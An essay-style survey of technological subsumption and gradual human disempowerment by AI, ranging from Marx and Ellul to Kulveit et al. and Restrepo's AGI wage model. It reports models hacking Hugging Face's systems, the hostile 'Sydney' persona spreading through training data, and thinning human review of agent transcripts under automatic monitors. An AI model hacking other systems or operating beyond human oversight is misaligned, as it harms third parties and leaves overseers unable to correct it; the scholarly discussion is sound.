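# Technological subsumption of humanity and full collaboration with AI

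## What it would mean for technology to subsume people

Technological subsumption of humanity is the prospect that people come to act as working parts of technical systems whose organisation and aims they no longer set. The idea grew out of nineteenth-century writing on factories. It matters more now that AI systems draft, plan and recommend, because people used to direct their machines through such work. Under full collaboration with AI, people would do nearly all their thinking and work jointly with it. Some writers expect this to complete the absorption of people into technical systems. Others regard it as the best protection against absorption, since people who work inside a process can at least see and steer it. A few would welcome a union of people and technology.

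### Marx's two kinds of subsumption

In logic, to subsume is to place a particular case under a general rule. Karl Marx applied the word to labour. *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, a collection of manuscripts, distinguishes two ways in which capital takes over labour. As Giladi (2024) explains in *The Emergence of Marx's Concept of Subsumption*, formal subsumption turns people into wage labourers, and real subsumption alters their labour. Under formal subsumption, a peasant who farmed for himself becomes a day labourer on another man's farm. He ploughs much as before, but someone else now directs him and has a reason to lengthen his day. Under real subsumption, employers change the work itself by dividing tasks, bringing in machinery, applying science and producing on a large scale.

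For Marx, real subsumption always includes formal subsumption, which can also exist alone. He also expected real subsumption to spread from trade to trade. Mechanical spinning led to mechanical weaving, and machines for spinning cotton led to machines for spinning wool, linen and silk.

In the manuscripts, Marx also treated dependence, however harsh, as something less than subsumption. A moneylender in India who advanced raw material to a craftsman at ruinous interest had not subsumed the craftsman's work even formally, because the craftsman still ran production without the lender's involvement. Nor did Marx think that subsumption always made people worse off. A slave who became a wage labourer had moved up, while an independent peasant who became one had moved down, so how much people lose depends on how much they controlled before.

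The image of people as machine parts comes from an earlier text, Marx's *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), notebooks from the 1850s. Marx describes an automatic system of machinery in which the workers are merely "conscious linkages". On the next page, he writes of labour as subsumed under the process of the machinery, whose unity no longer lies in the workers. The passage is known as the "Fragment on Machines", a title an Italian translator gave it in 1964. *Marx against Marx*, a critical reading of the fragment, calls the title regrettable, since Marx's point was that a connected system was displacing standalone tools and devices. The distinction matters because people fill some of the positions in a connected system, rather than using it as they would a single tool. According to Marx, these positions come about as the division of labour makes each worker's operations more and more mechanical,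 until at some point a mechanism can take the worker's place.

### From capital to technology

Marx linked the machinery to its owners. He saw the power that ruled the factory worker as a form of capital, and its purpose as profit. If technology replaces capital in the definition, it becomes less clear who sets the aims. A system of software, technical standards, contracts and deadlines can have hundreds of owners, none of whom can change its direction alone, and the people at the top may serve it much as the clerks do. Marx came close to this idea when he described the capitalist as someone who performs a function of capital.

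Technological subsumption also covers more people than Marx's concept. Marx wrote about those who sell their labour, but a technical system also takes in people who do not work for it, such as the applicant who fills in its forms and the patient whose symptoms it sorts. People's place in a technical system is less secure than workers' place under capital. In Marx's theory, surplus value comes from living labour, so capital cannot do without workers altogether. No similar argument guarantees people a position in a technical system once machines can do everything the position requires.

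A Marxist can object that technology has no aims, and that talk of technology absorbing people hides whoever profits from it. Marx used the term "mystification" for the error of seeing workers' productive powers as powers of capital. The newer version is seeing decisions by vendors and shareholders as the momentum of machines. In many cases the objection is surely right. It also suggests testing whether anybody, including the owners, could change the system's direction without giving up more than they would accept. If the owners could but prefer not to, the people inside are subordinate to the owners, and technology is the means. If nobody could, it makes sense to say that the system itself has absorbed them. Most actual cases probably lie somewhere between.

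### A planning office

Suppose a town's planning office has eight clerks. An application for a loft extension arrives on a four-page form. A clerk checks it against the local plan, looks up what the office decided for similar houses, writes a permit or a refusal and takes it to a senior officer to sign. The law allows the office eight weeks to do this.

The town then buys an AI system that puts the files in order and writes a draft for each, which a clerk reads and corrects. This is formal subsumption because the system takes charge of the drafting while the form, the checks, the signature and the eight weeks all stay. If the system breaks down for a fortnight, the clerks open the files and write the permits themselves, and the only result is a backlog.

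Some years later the council rebuilds the office around the system. Architects now submit a digital model of the building with several thousand entries, in a format that nobody reads by eye. The system can decide within three days, so that becomes the legal limit. Six of the eight clerks leave. The two who remain watch a screen that shows unusual cases, and nobody keeps up the old index of precedents. If the system breaks down for a fortnight, building work now stops across the town. Even a clerk who remembered every rule could not do the job by hand, because the files are too large, the deadline is too short and there are too few colleagues. This is real subsumption even if the clerks have forgotten nothing, though they may well forget a good deal later.

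Residents may be better off, since their permits come sooner and similar cases may be treated more alike. The councillors can still vote to raise the height limit for new houses, so the rebuilt office has subsumed its clerks but not yet the town. That would change if the councillors could adopt only rules that the data format could express, and if leaving the system had become too expensive for any council to propose.

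### Four things that subsumption is not

Subsumption differs from replacement in that people keep working, but on the system's terms. In the rebuilt office, the system has replaced six clerks and subsumed two. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found examples of replacement and something close to subsumption when it interviewed 58 of its customers. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese summary of the November 2026 report, says that only two of the 58 firms reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, although about two-thirds said that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Five firms had dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI. These dismissals are the nearest thing to subsumption in the interviews, because the work remained but employees were no longer free to do it in the old way. Anthropic interviewed only its own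 customers, so the firms are not a representative sample of the economy.

An AI takeover usually means an AI seizing control against human resistance, often suddenly. Subsumption happens gradually and doesn't require a hostile machine. The council could have approved every change in the planning office by a comfortable majority.

Bodily merger, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, concerns where the technology is located. People can be subsumed without it, as the two remaining clerks are thoroughly part of the system but have no implants. A patient with an implant, meanwhile, may control everything it does. Subsumption also differs from extinction because it requires living people, who might be numerous, healthy and rich. It could make extinction more or less likely, but either claim needs its own argument.

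People might also lose agency, autonomy or influence while they are alive and well. Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them. Autonomy is governing oneself by one's own values and reasons, and philosophers dispute how much a person can depend on others and still be autonomous. Influence is the power of people, singly or together, to change what institutions and technical systems do. A clerk in the rebuilt office still has agency because she can look for another job or flag a case that troubles her. She may also live by her own values. But if her flags change nothing and her union has nobody to bargain with, she has lost her influence over how the town builds. Disempowerment can mean that loss or the loss of the ability to see, judge and act by one's own values, and either can happen without the other.

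### A scale of collaboration

People can hand over much or little to an AI system. The steps below run from least to most.

| Step | In the planning office |
|---|---|
| Tool | A clerk decides and writes. The AI measures a plot or corrects a sentence when she asks. |
| Adviser | The AI suggests a refusal and gives grounds. The clerk weighs them and writes the decision. |
| Delegate with review | The AI writes the decision. The clerk reads every draft before it goes out. |
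| AI leading under human supervision | The AI takes a file from start to finish. The clerk watches the flow and steps in on exceptions. |
| No human role | The AI receives, decides and issues, and corrects its own procedure when something goes wrong. |

The office under the old procedure is at the third step, and the rebuilt office is at the fourth. Marx's description of the human being as the "watchman and regulator" of production fits the clerk at the fourth step well.

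The scale measures how much of the work the AI does, which is different from how far technology has subsumed people. A clerk with nothing but a spelling checker may work to quotas and rules she has no say in, much as Marx's day labourer ploughed in the old way under a new master. Residents of two towns may also collaborate with AI to the same degree, letting it lead, while only those in the first town govern it. In the first town, the council writes the rules, hears appeals, overturns decisions and has twice changed supplier. In the second, the supplier revises the rules in quarterly updates and the council learns of them afterwards. Full collaboration, which could sit at the third or fourth step of the scale, therefore leaves open who decides.

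### How far collaboration has gone

Most firms are not close to technological subsumption. The share of American firms that report using AI in the US Census Bureau's survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026). A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its work around AI or only bought a few subscriptions, so the figure doesn't measure how deeply firms use AI.

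The companies that build AI have gone furthest in handing work over to it, and they publish the most about doing so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how coding changed at the company. People wrote the code until 2023. For the next two years they copied short snippets from chatbots, and then coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) began to write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs.

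The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes level AL0 as no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains as the AI finding the problem, working out what to do, and building, testing and deploying the solution with no human involved. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about 64% or more was at AL3, the level that best matches delegation with review.

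Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If the models tend to overrate Claude's part in the work, the index will be too high. A steady bias would distort the 26% figure more than the steep rise since February.

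METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found something similar when it worked with Anthropic from August to late October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though these might soon matter more. That is compatible with an index that rates most work below "leads". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment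 on trust.

It is harder to establish what supervision amounts to in practice. Raj reports that some 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any moment in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second one flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. Employees also direct and check their own agents, but that is becoming difficult. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that, in an October study of its staff, Anthropic estimated that reading everything from interactive Claude sessions could fill more than half the working week in some teams. A team that stops reading everything has moved from the third step of the scale towards the fourth, perhaps without deciding to.

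The same study found that by August, the agents employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. Running time doesn't measure useful output, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This may show that people still control the agents, but it may equally explain why a company in a hurry would want fewer points where agents have to wait.

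Anthropic shows some signs of rebuilding its work around the system, as the planning office did in its second stage. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of juniors among its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. But the company was also growing fast and changing its structure, and the study cannot separate the effects of those changes from the effects of AI. The study also does not show that staff could no longer work in the old way, which real subsumption would require.

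In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said the system works under human direction and that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported in the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. On this account, people at OpenAI set the aims and hand over much of the execution. Setting the aims does not guarantee control over how the models pursue them. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The people who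 set the priorities are also the staff of one firm, and their control over its research gives no influence to the far larger number of people who will live with the results.

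## The view that technical systems absorb the people who use them

Long before computers, several writers argued that technology as a whole determines its own direction, and that the people who build and own machines mostly follow it. They thought that ordinary people making sensible choices could produce a system that none of them directed, and their reasons had little to do with how clever the machines were.

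### Butler's machines

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines also descend from simpler ancestors, as the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people do the selecting by building more of whatever serves them well. He concluded that humanity was creating its own successor, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need someone to feed and repair them.

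Butler later worked the letter into *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, where the argument appears as a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. He wrote to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*) that he had only wanted to show how a little ingenuity can defend an absurd proposition. The argument is better than he claimed. The treatise speculates at length about conscious steam engines, but its best passages don't depend on that speculation.

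One of these passages is about competition. Machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so people do it for them. A mill owner is free to keep his old looms when a rival buys better ones, but he will lose his trade, so looms keep improving whether or not the owners want them to.

In another passage, Butler argues that people had become dependent on steam. It had allowed the population to grow, so giving it up would not return them to the life they had before. He compares the effect to doubling the population overnight with no extra food. He also describes an engine driver who has agency but no influence over where the railway goes. The driver can stop the train whenever he pleases, but he pleases to do so only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line.

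The treatise persuades Butler's imaginary nation to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, and civil wars then nearly ruin the country.

### Ellul's argument

Jacques Ellul, who taught law at Bordeaux, gave the view its fullest form in *The Technological Society* (1954). His argument starts from the concept of "technique". P2P Foundation's *Technological Society* quotes his definition, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", in every field of human activity and for a given stage of development. Technique therefore includes filing systems, advertising campaigns and methods of running a political party, as well as machinery.

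Ellul next argued that the most efficient method displaces the others. He thought that once people have measured the results of two methods, they can no more choose between them than they can choose whether four is greater than three. In his view, the person who appears to decide only records the outcome. Any group that prefers tradition or personal judgement then has to compete with groups that use the efficient method, and it loses unless it gives up its freedom of choice and adopts that method too. Ellul gave the example of a state under attack from propaganda, which gains nothing by appealing to culture or religion and so makes propaganda of its own. He thus extended Butler's point about competition from looms to methods of every kind.

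Technical solutions also create problems that only more technique can solve. In an example Ellul took from the growth of cities, households make housework easier by installing disposal units that wash kitchen waste down the sink. The waste pollutes the rivers that supply the city's drinking water. Bacteria can break it down, but they need a great deal of oxygen, so somebody must now find a way to oxygenate rivers, which nobody who bought a disposal unit had asked for. Ellul called this process self-augmentation and stated two laws of it. Within a given civilisation technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically, because each new technique can combine with the existing ones.

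Finally, no one directs the system as a whole. Thousands of people make small improvements to different parts of it, until anyone competent can take the next large step. Ellul pointed out that research on splitting the atom had reached almost the same stage in five countries by 1939. No technician understands all the techniques that a modern society uses, and a politician who wants to restrain those techniques needs other techniques to do so. Robert K. Merton, the American sociologist who wrote the foreword to the English edition, stressed that Ellul did not blame a plot or a villain.

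Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. He said he was describing what would probably happen if people did not resist, and he named three things that could prove him wrong: a general war, a growing number of people determined to assert their freedom, and an intervention by God. He offered no solution, because he saw none in the existing facts.

### Why people go along with it

If people are losing control in this way, it is odd that so few object. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse tried to explain why in a 1941 essay, *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*. He described a man driving to a distant place who picks his route from a highway map, follows the signs and admires the view where the planners have built a parking space. Other people have already thought of everything, so the driver does best by obeying, and he would look like a crank if he insisted on going his own way. Marcuse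 used the term "technological rationality" for the habit of judging an action by how well it works within the existing arrangements. To people who think this way, an objection to the arrangements themselves begins to sound unreasonable.

*One-Dimensional Man* (1964) applied the idea to whole societies. Marcuse thought that rich industrial countries kept people loyal by satisfying their wants, many of which the system had produced. Unlike Ellul, he believed that these arrangements served particular interests and that a freer society could build a different technology.

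In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of people's aims to suit the available means. For example, an agency that has built rockets and hired engineers looks for missions that will use them. Winner observed that the organisations behind large technical systems seek missions to match their capabilities, shape the demand they claim to meet, and gain a hold over the political bodies that regulate them. In the planning office, reverse adaptation would begin when a councillor, without being overruled by anyone, dropped a proposal to protect the character of a street because the data format had no field for it. After a few years, councillors might stop thinking of such proposals.

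In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner added that people sleepwalk through changes in the conditions of their lives. They consider one device at a time, asking whether it is useful and what side effects it has. But adopting the car also changed where people live, how they shop and whether children can play in the street, and no one put that way of life to a vote. Winner compared such changes to legislation, which people normally expect to debate before it binds them.

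### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist who became a professor of geology at Duke University, reached similar conclusions by treating technology as a part of the Earth, alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) defines the technosphere as the network made up of the world's people and technological artefacts. It includes transistors and farm soils as well as armies, schools and governments. Haff accepts that human ideas and skills were essential to its emergence, but says that it grew piecemeal, through feedback that hardly anyone understood.

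*Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff 2014) sums up the relation between the technosphere and its human parts in six rules, four of which concern influence. The rule of inaccessibility is that large components of the technosphere cannot act directly on individuals. A tax authority, for instance, reaches a person only through something of human size, such as a letter or an official. The more general rule of reciprocity is that people can interact directly only with systems of about their own size. They can handle a phone, but not a single transistor inside it or the whole network. The rule of impotence is that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems, and the rule of control is that nobody can control a system with a wider range of behaviours than their own.

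Under the other two rules, most people must do some work that keeps the technosphere running (performance), and the technosphere must provide most people with surroundings in which they can survive and do that work (provision). Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* describes the same exchange in everyday life, where people pay for electricity, maintain their own routers and cars, and so "work for infrastructure as much as infrastructure works for us".

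The rule of control seems to fit the rebuilt planning office well. The system reads several thousand entries for each building and can combine them in more ways than two clerks could list. The clerks see only the cases it marks as unusual, so they never see a mistake that it treats as ordinary. Yet the rule is too strong as Haff states it. He draws on the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to meet the disturbances that threaten what it is trying to keep steady. The regulator may need far fewer responses than there are things the system can do. A council that wants no house above nine metres can send someone out with a measuring pole and fine the supplier for each house that is too tall, without understanding the software. The council can control height this way, but not anything it hasn't thought to measure.

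The rule of provision explains how the office treats its staff. The two remaining clerks get salaries, training and decent screens because the unusual cases still need human judgement. The rule gives them no say over planning policy and gives nothing to the six clerks who left. Haff draws this conclusion for society at large in a passage quoted in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Ribeiro Mendes, 2021). He writes that, from the technosphere's point of view, sick and homeless people who cannot work in its support are "broken parts", which the system in effect discards unless someone can make them serviceable again.

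According to Ribeiro Mendes, Donges and his colleagues judged this way of looking at people incompatible with the humanistic outlook behind sustainable development. *The Technosphere in Earth system analysis* (Donges, Lucht and colleagues, 2017) proposes studying technology and society as evolving together, each changing the other. Haff answers that a detached physical view shows which humane goals people can reach. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't establish that his rules are true.

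### Does the view predict anything?

No evidence could disprove parts of the view. Butler's 1863 letter calls for the destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, that proves people are already slaves. Ellul counts it as a gain in efficiency both when industrialists concentrated their plants and when they later tried to disperse them, because the old method had turned out to be less efficient "from another point of view". If any reason for changing a method counts as efficiency, then the most efficient method wins by definition. His law that progress is irreversible is similarly hard to disprove, because it covers technique as a whole and no technique in particular. The fact that airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003 therefore doesn't contradict it.

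Ellul was sometimes wrong when he made specific predictions. He endorsed the Marxist forecast that capitalism could not absorb technical progress and that the advance of technique would crush it. The Soviet Union, whose defenders claimed it let technique develop freely, collapsed in 1991, while capitalist firms went on inventing. Haff's theory implies that world energy use will tend to keep rising. It has risen in most years, but we would expect the same if people simply like things such as warm houses and foreign holidays.

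A narrower version of the view could be tested. Organisations should converge on the same methods, whatever their aims, where they compete closely and can easily measure results, but should keep differing where competition is weak or results are hard to measure. Ports under both communist and capitalist governments converted to the same steel container within a few decades, which supports the first prediction. The second also looks right, since schools, courts and kitchens still vary a great deal between countries with the same technology. So the view seems to describe some parts of life well and others badly, and Ellul claimed much more than that.

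### Feenberg's objection

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied under Marcuse, thinks Ellul and others like him mistake the result of a struggle for something inevitable. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) and earlier essays, he argues that technical considerations alone rarely settle a design. Several versions of a device would usually work, and the one adopted reflects who had a say in the choice. Afterwards people forget the alternatives, and that design looks like the only rational choice.

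One of his cases is the steamboat boiler. By his account, exploding boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people in the United States between 1816, when someone first proposed regulation, and 1852, when Congress imposed it. Once the law required thicker walls and safety valves, these became part of what engineers meant by a boiler, and nobody now regards them as a sacrifice of efficiency. Another case is Minitel, a network of small terminals that the French telephone service gave to households in the early 1980s for looking up information. Users found ways to send each other messages and began using the network to meet people.

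The boilers show a weakness in Ellul's comparison with three and four. Numbers lie on a single scale, but boilers differ in price, weight, power and the risk of killing passengers. There is no most efficient boiler until someone decides how much each of these counts, and that decision is political even when engineers make it.

A defender of Ellul can grant all this and reply that the reformers had several advantages. Passengers could see that boilers exploded. A single legislature could regulate every owner on American rivers, so careful owners did not lose business to careless ones. The country could also take thirty-six years without losing the power to act, although the delay harmed thousands of people. Minitel's users changed the network's purpose by tying more of their lives to it. They steered the system from inside, which is different from being able to leave it, and many such successes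 on separate systems need not add up to a direction that anyone chose.

Feenberg's cases refute the claim that technology has only one possible course. The reply supports a weaker claim, that competition and dependence can eliminate the alternatives before anyone contests them. In the planning office, anyone who objected to the data format needed to do so before the six clerks left.

### What carries over to AI

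The argument from competition applies to AI almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on what the machine is or whether it has aims of its own. A software firm that reads every line its AI writes has to compete with firms that read less.

The automatic monitors that Anthropic runs over its agents also closely resemble Ellul's disposal units. The monitors may work well, but they are further systems that somebody has to check. Reverse adaptation is a risk too. AI is easiest to trust where a machine can test the result, as with code that passes or fails, so managers who want to hand over more work have a reason to prefer goals that can be tested this way.

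Other claims of Ellul's fit the assembly line better than AI. He expected the "one best way" to mean that everyone would be treated alike, but an AI system can write a different letter to every applicant, so people might feel better looked after as their influence shrinks. He also described technical progress as anonymous, which is less true of AI than it was of the steam engine. A few companies train the leading models, and legislators can regulate them as Congress regulated the steamboat owners. Whether any of those companies could slow down alone without giving up more than it would accept again depends on competition.

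The assumption most at risk is that machines will go on needing people. Butler's hope that machines would treat people kindly was based on it, and he wrote at one point that the breeding of machines would always remain in human hands. Ellul thought people would always be necessary, even if anyone with the right training would do. Haff's rule of provision depends on this assumption too, since the technosphere has to support people only because they keep it running. If AI systems could do that work instead, the rule would no longer protect anyone.

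## The view that people lose influence once institutions stop needing them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop the assumption that machines will go on needing people. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them, and that AI could remove this protection slowly, without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in ability. They published the paper in January 2025 and presented a version of it, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The argument has six claims:

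1. People act on large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' own need for human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
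4. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several fail together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Someone who thinks that present institutions serve people badly can still accept the argument. It requires only that institutions would serve people worse if they no longer needed them.

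### Two kinds of control

People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. Implicit control works without anyone intending it. A government that needs engineers pays for schools, and a ruler whose soldiers come from the general population has to be careful about ordering them to act against it. In the old planning office, residents had explicit control because they elected the councillors, and some implicit control because the eight clerks who wrote the permits lived in the town and would have been slow to approve a plan to demolish their own streets. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it.

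Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts a shop only if the boycotters account for much of its sales. An election decides who governs because officials, police and soldiers act on the result. AI could therefore weaken unions, consumers and voters even if nobody changed the law on strikes or elections.

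### The economy, culture and the state

According to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyers earn money from their own work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do that other work too, most income will no longer go to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what workers want.

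Competition would push firms in this direction, as it pushed Butler's mill owner. Kulveit and colleagues add pressures specific to AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human specialist needs years of training. Minimum wages and social contributions raise the cost of employing people but not of running software. Even before AI can do a trade well, students who expect it to take over may stop training for that trade, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more need for AI.

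Culture has so far needed people to spread it. A recipe spreads because it feeds those who cook it, and a sect that tells its members to starve themselves tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this has limited how harmful a culture could become, and that the limit might disappear once AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas by themselves. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models, some of which behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. Much of the spread also came from people who found Sydney interesting, so the case is weak evidence that a culture could survive without human interest.

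Governments have needed people to pay taxes, do administrative work, and serve in armies and police forces. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states towards wider political rights. They cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income, as a warning. Rulers who do not depend on taxpayers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and listen less to everyone else. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. AI could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, and help a government stop a protest before it grows.

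The comparison with oil has limits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't always weaken a government's ties to its citizens. But Norway still taxes its citizens' work and employs them as officials, police officers and judges, and AI might in time make both unnecessary.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because influence between them can run in either direction. A government could tax firms that replace their workers, and voters could punish a government that failed to. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing people could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, then use the favourable laws to make more money.

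Successfully restoring people's influence in one area can weaken it in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens who used to fund the government come to depend on it, which gives it power over them and removes the leverage they had as taxpayers. A government that polices AI-made culture may protect people from manipulation, but it also gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more power would help restrain the state, but it would also expose the state to whatever AI had persuaded voters to believe.

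*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the forum LessWrong that its author calls very rough, contains some of the most detailed objections to the paper. In the discussion below the notes, the critic asks why the three systems would not reinforce one another for the better, since they start out serving people fairly well. The links alone do not determine whether the systems will get better or worse for people, so the argument needs a common pressure on all three. Kulveit and colleagues find it in the benefits of using AI: companies want profits, states want an advantage over rival states, and individuals want patient company and cheap advice.

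### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Workers still earn 60 units, so at unchanged prices they can buy everything they bought before. But everyone else's income has risen from 40 units to 940, so firms seeking revenue will mostly produce for other customers.

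Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people keep or even increase their wealth while losing influence over society as a whole. This could be hard to notice during an economic boom. They compare its cultural form to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. In politics, elections might continue while AI systems draft the laws, advise politicians on which to pass and interpret them.

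Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Suppose the workers in the example spend 30 of their 60 units on housing, food and energy. If AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until these necessities cost three times as much, the workers would need 90 units and could not afford them. Entertainment might be almost free at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They think absolute disempowerment could end in extinction. They also regard permanent relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, even if people live comfortably, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose.

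### Restrepo's model

The worked case assumes that wages hold steady while the economy grows. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar result. Restrepo, an economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He assumes that every kind of human work can eventually be done with a finite amount of computing power, however large, and that the total amount of computing power grows without limit.

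Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. His examples of supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand, include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics. He shows that computers will eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain wholly human.

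This seems to conflict with the theory of comparative advantage, that people and machines should each specialise in what they do relatively best. But if only people grew food, for example, the supply of everything else would rise with computing while the supply of food stayed the same. To keep growing, the economy would have to use computing in farming too.

If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up following a simple formula:

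*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Y* is output, *Q* is the total computing available, *H* is the computing needed to replicate all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing that her work saves. If replicating an hour of a surveyor's work would use computing that could otherwise produce £40 of goods, the surveyor earns £40 an hour, however large the economy becomes. Supplementary work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise firms would automate it.

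Labour's share of output is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. The worked case fits if *A* = 1, *H* = 60 and *Q* = 940. Doubling computing, *Q*, to 1,880 raises output from 1,000 to 1,940 but leaves wages at 60, so labour's share drops from 6% to about 3%.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, workers could earn more by withdrawing to a zone without AGI and producing as before, and competitive markets would already have exploited that gain. Individual workers could still lose heavily. If computing is scarce, wages adjust gradually as firms automate one task after another. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms, a worker's pay may drop overnight when AI learns the last task that only people with her skills could do.

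The guarantee on total wages supports the view that people could become less important without becoming poorer. But it assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers in the separate zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to arise. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. That would help landowners more than renters.

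The limit his result describes could also be far away. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations per second, and that of one human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the lowest estimate, eight billion brains have about 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. Labour's share could therefore remain large for a long time after AGI, unless AI does the same work with much less computing than a brain uses.

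Other economists get different results by changing an assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that at least one essential physical task can never be automated. Output then depends on the product of cognitive and physical work, and labour keeps a fixed share of output however much computing grows. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), wages fall as machines accumulate. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that wages could collapse and then recover if AI also speeds up research, although labour's share would keep falling.

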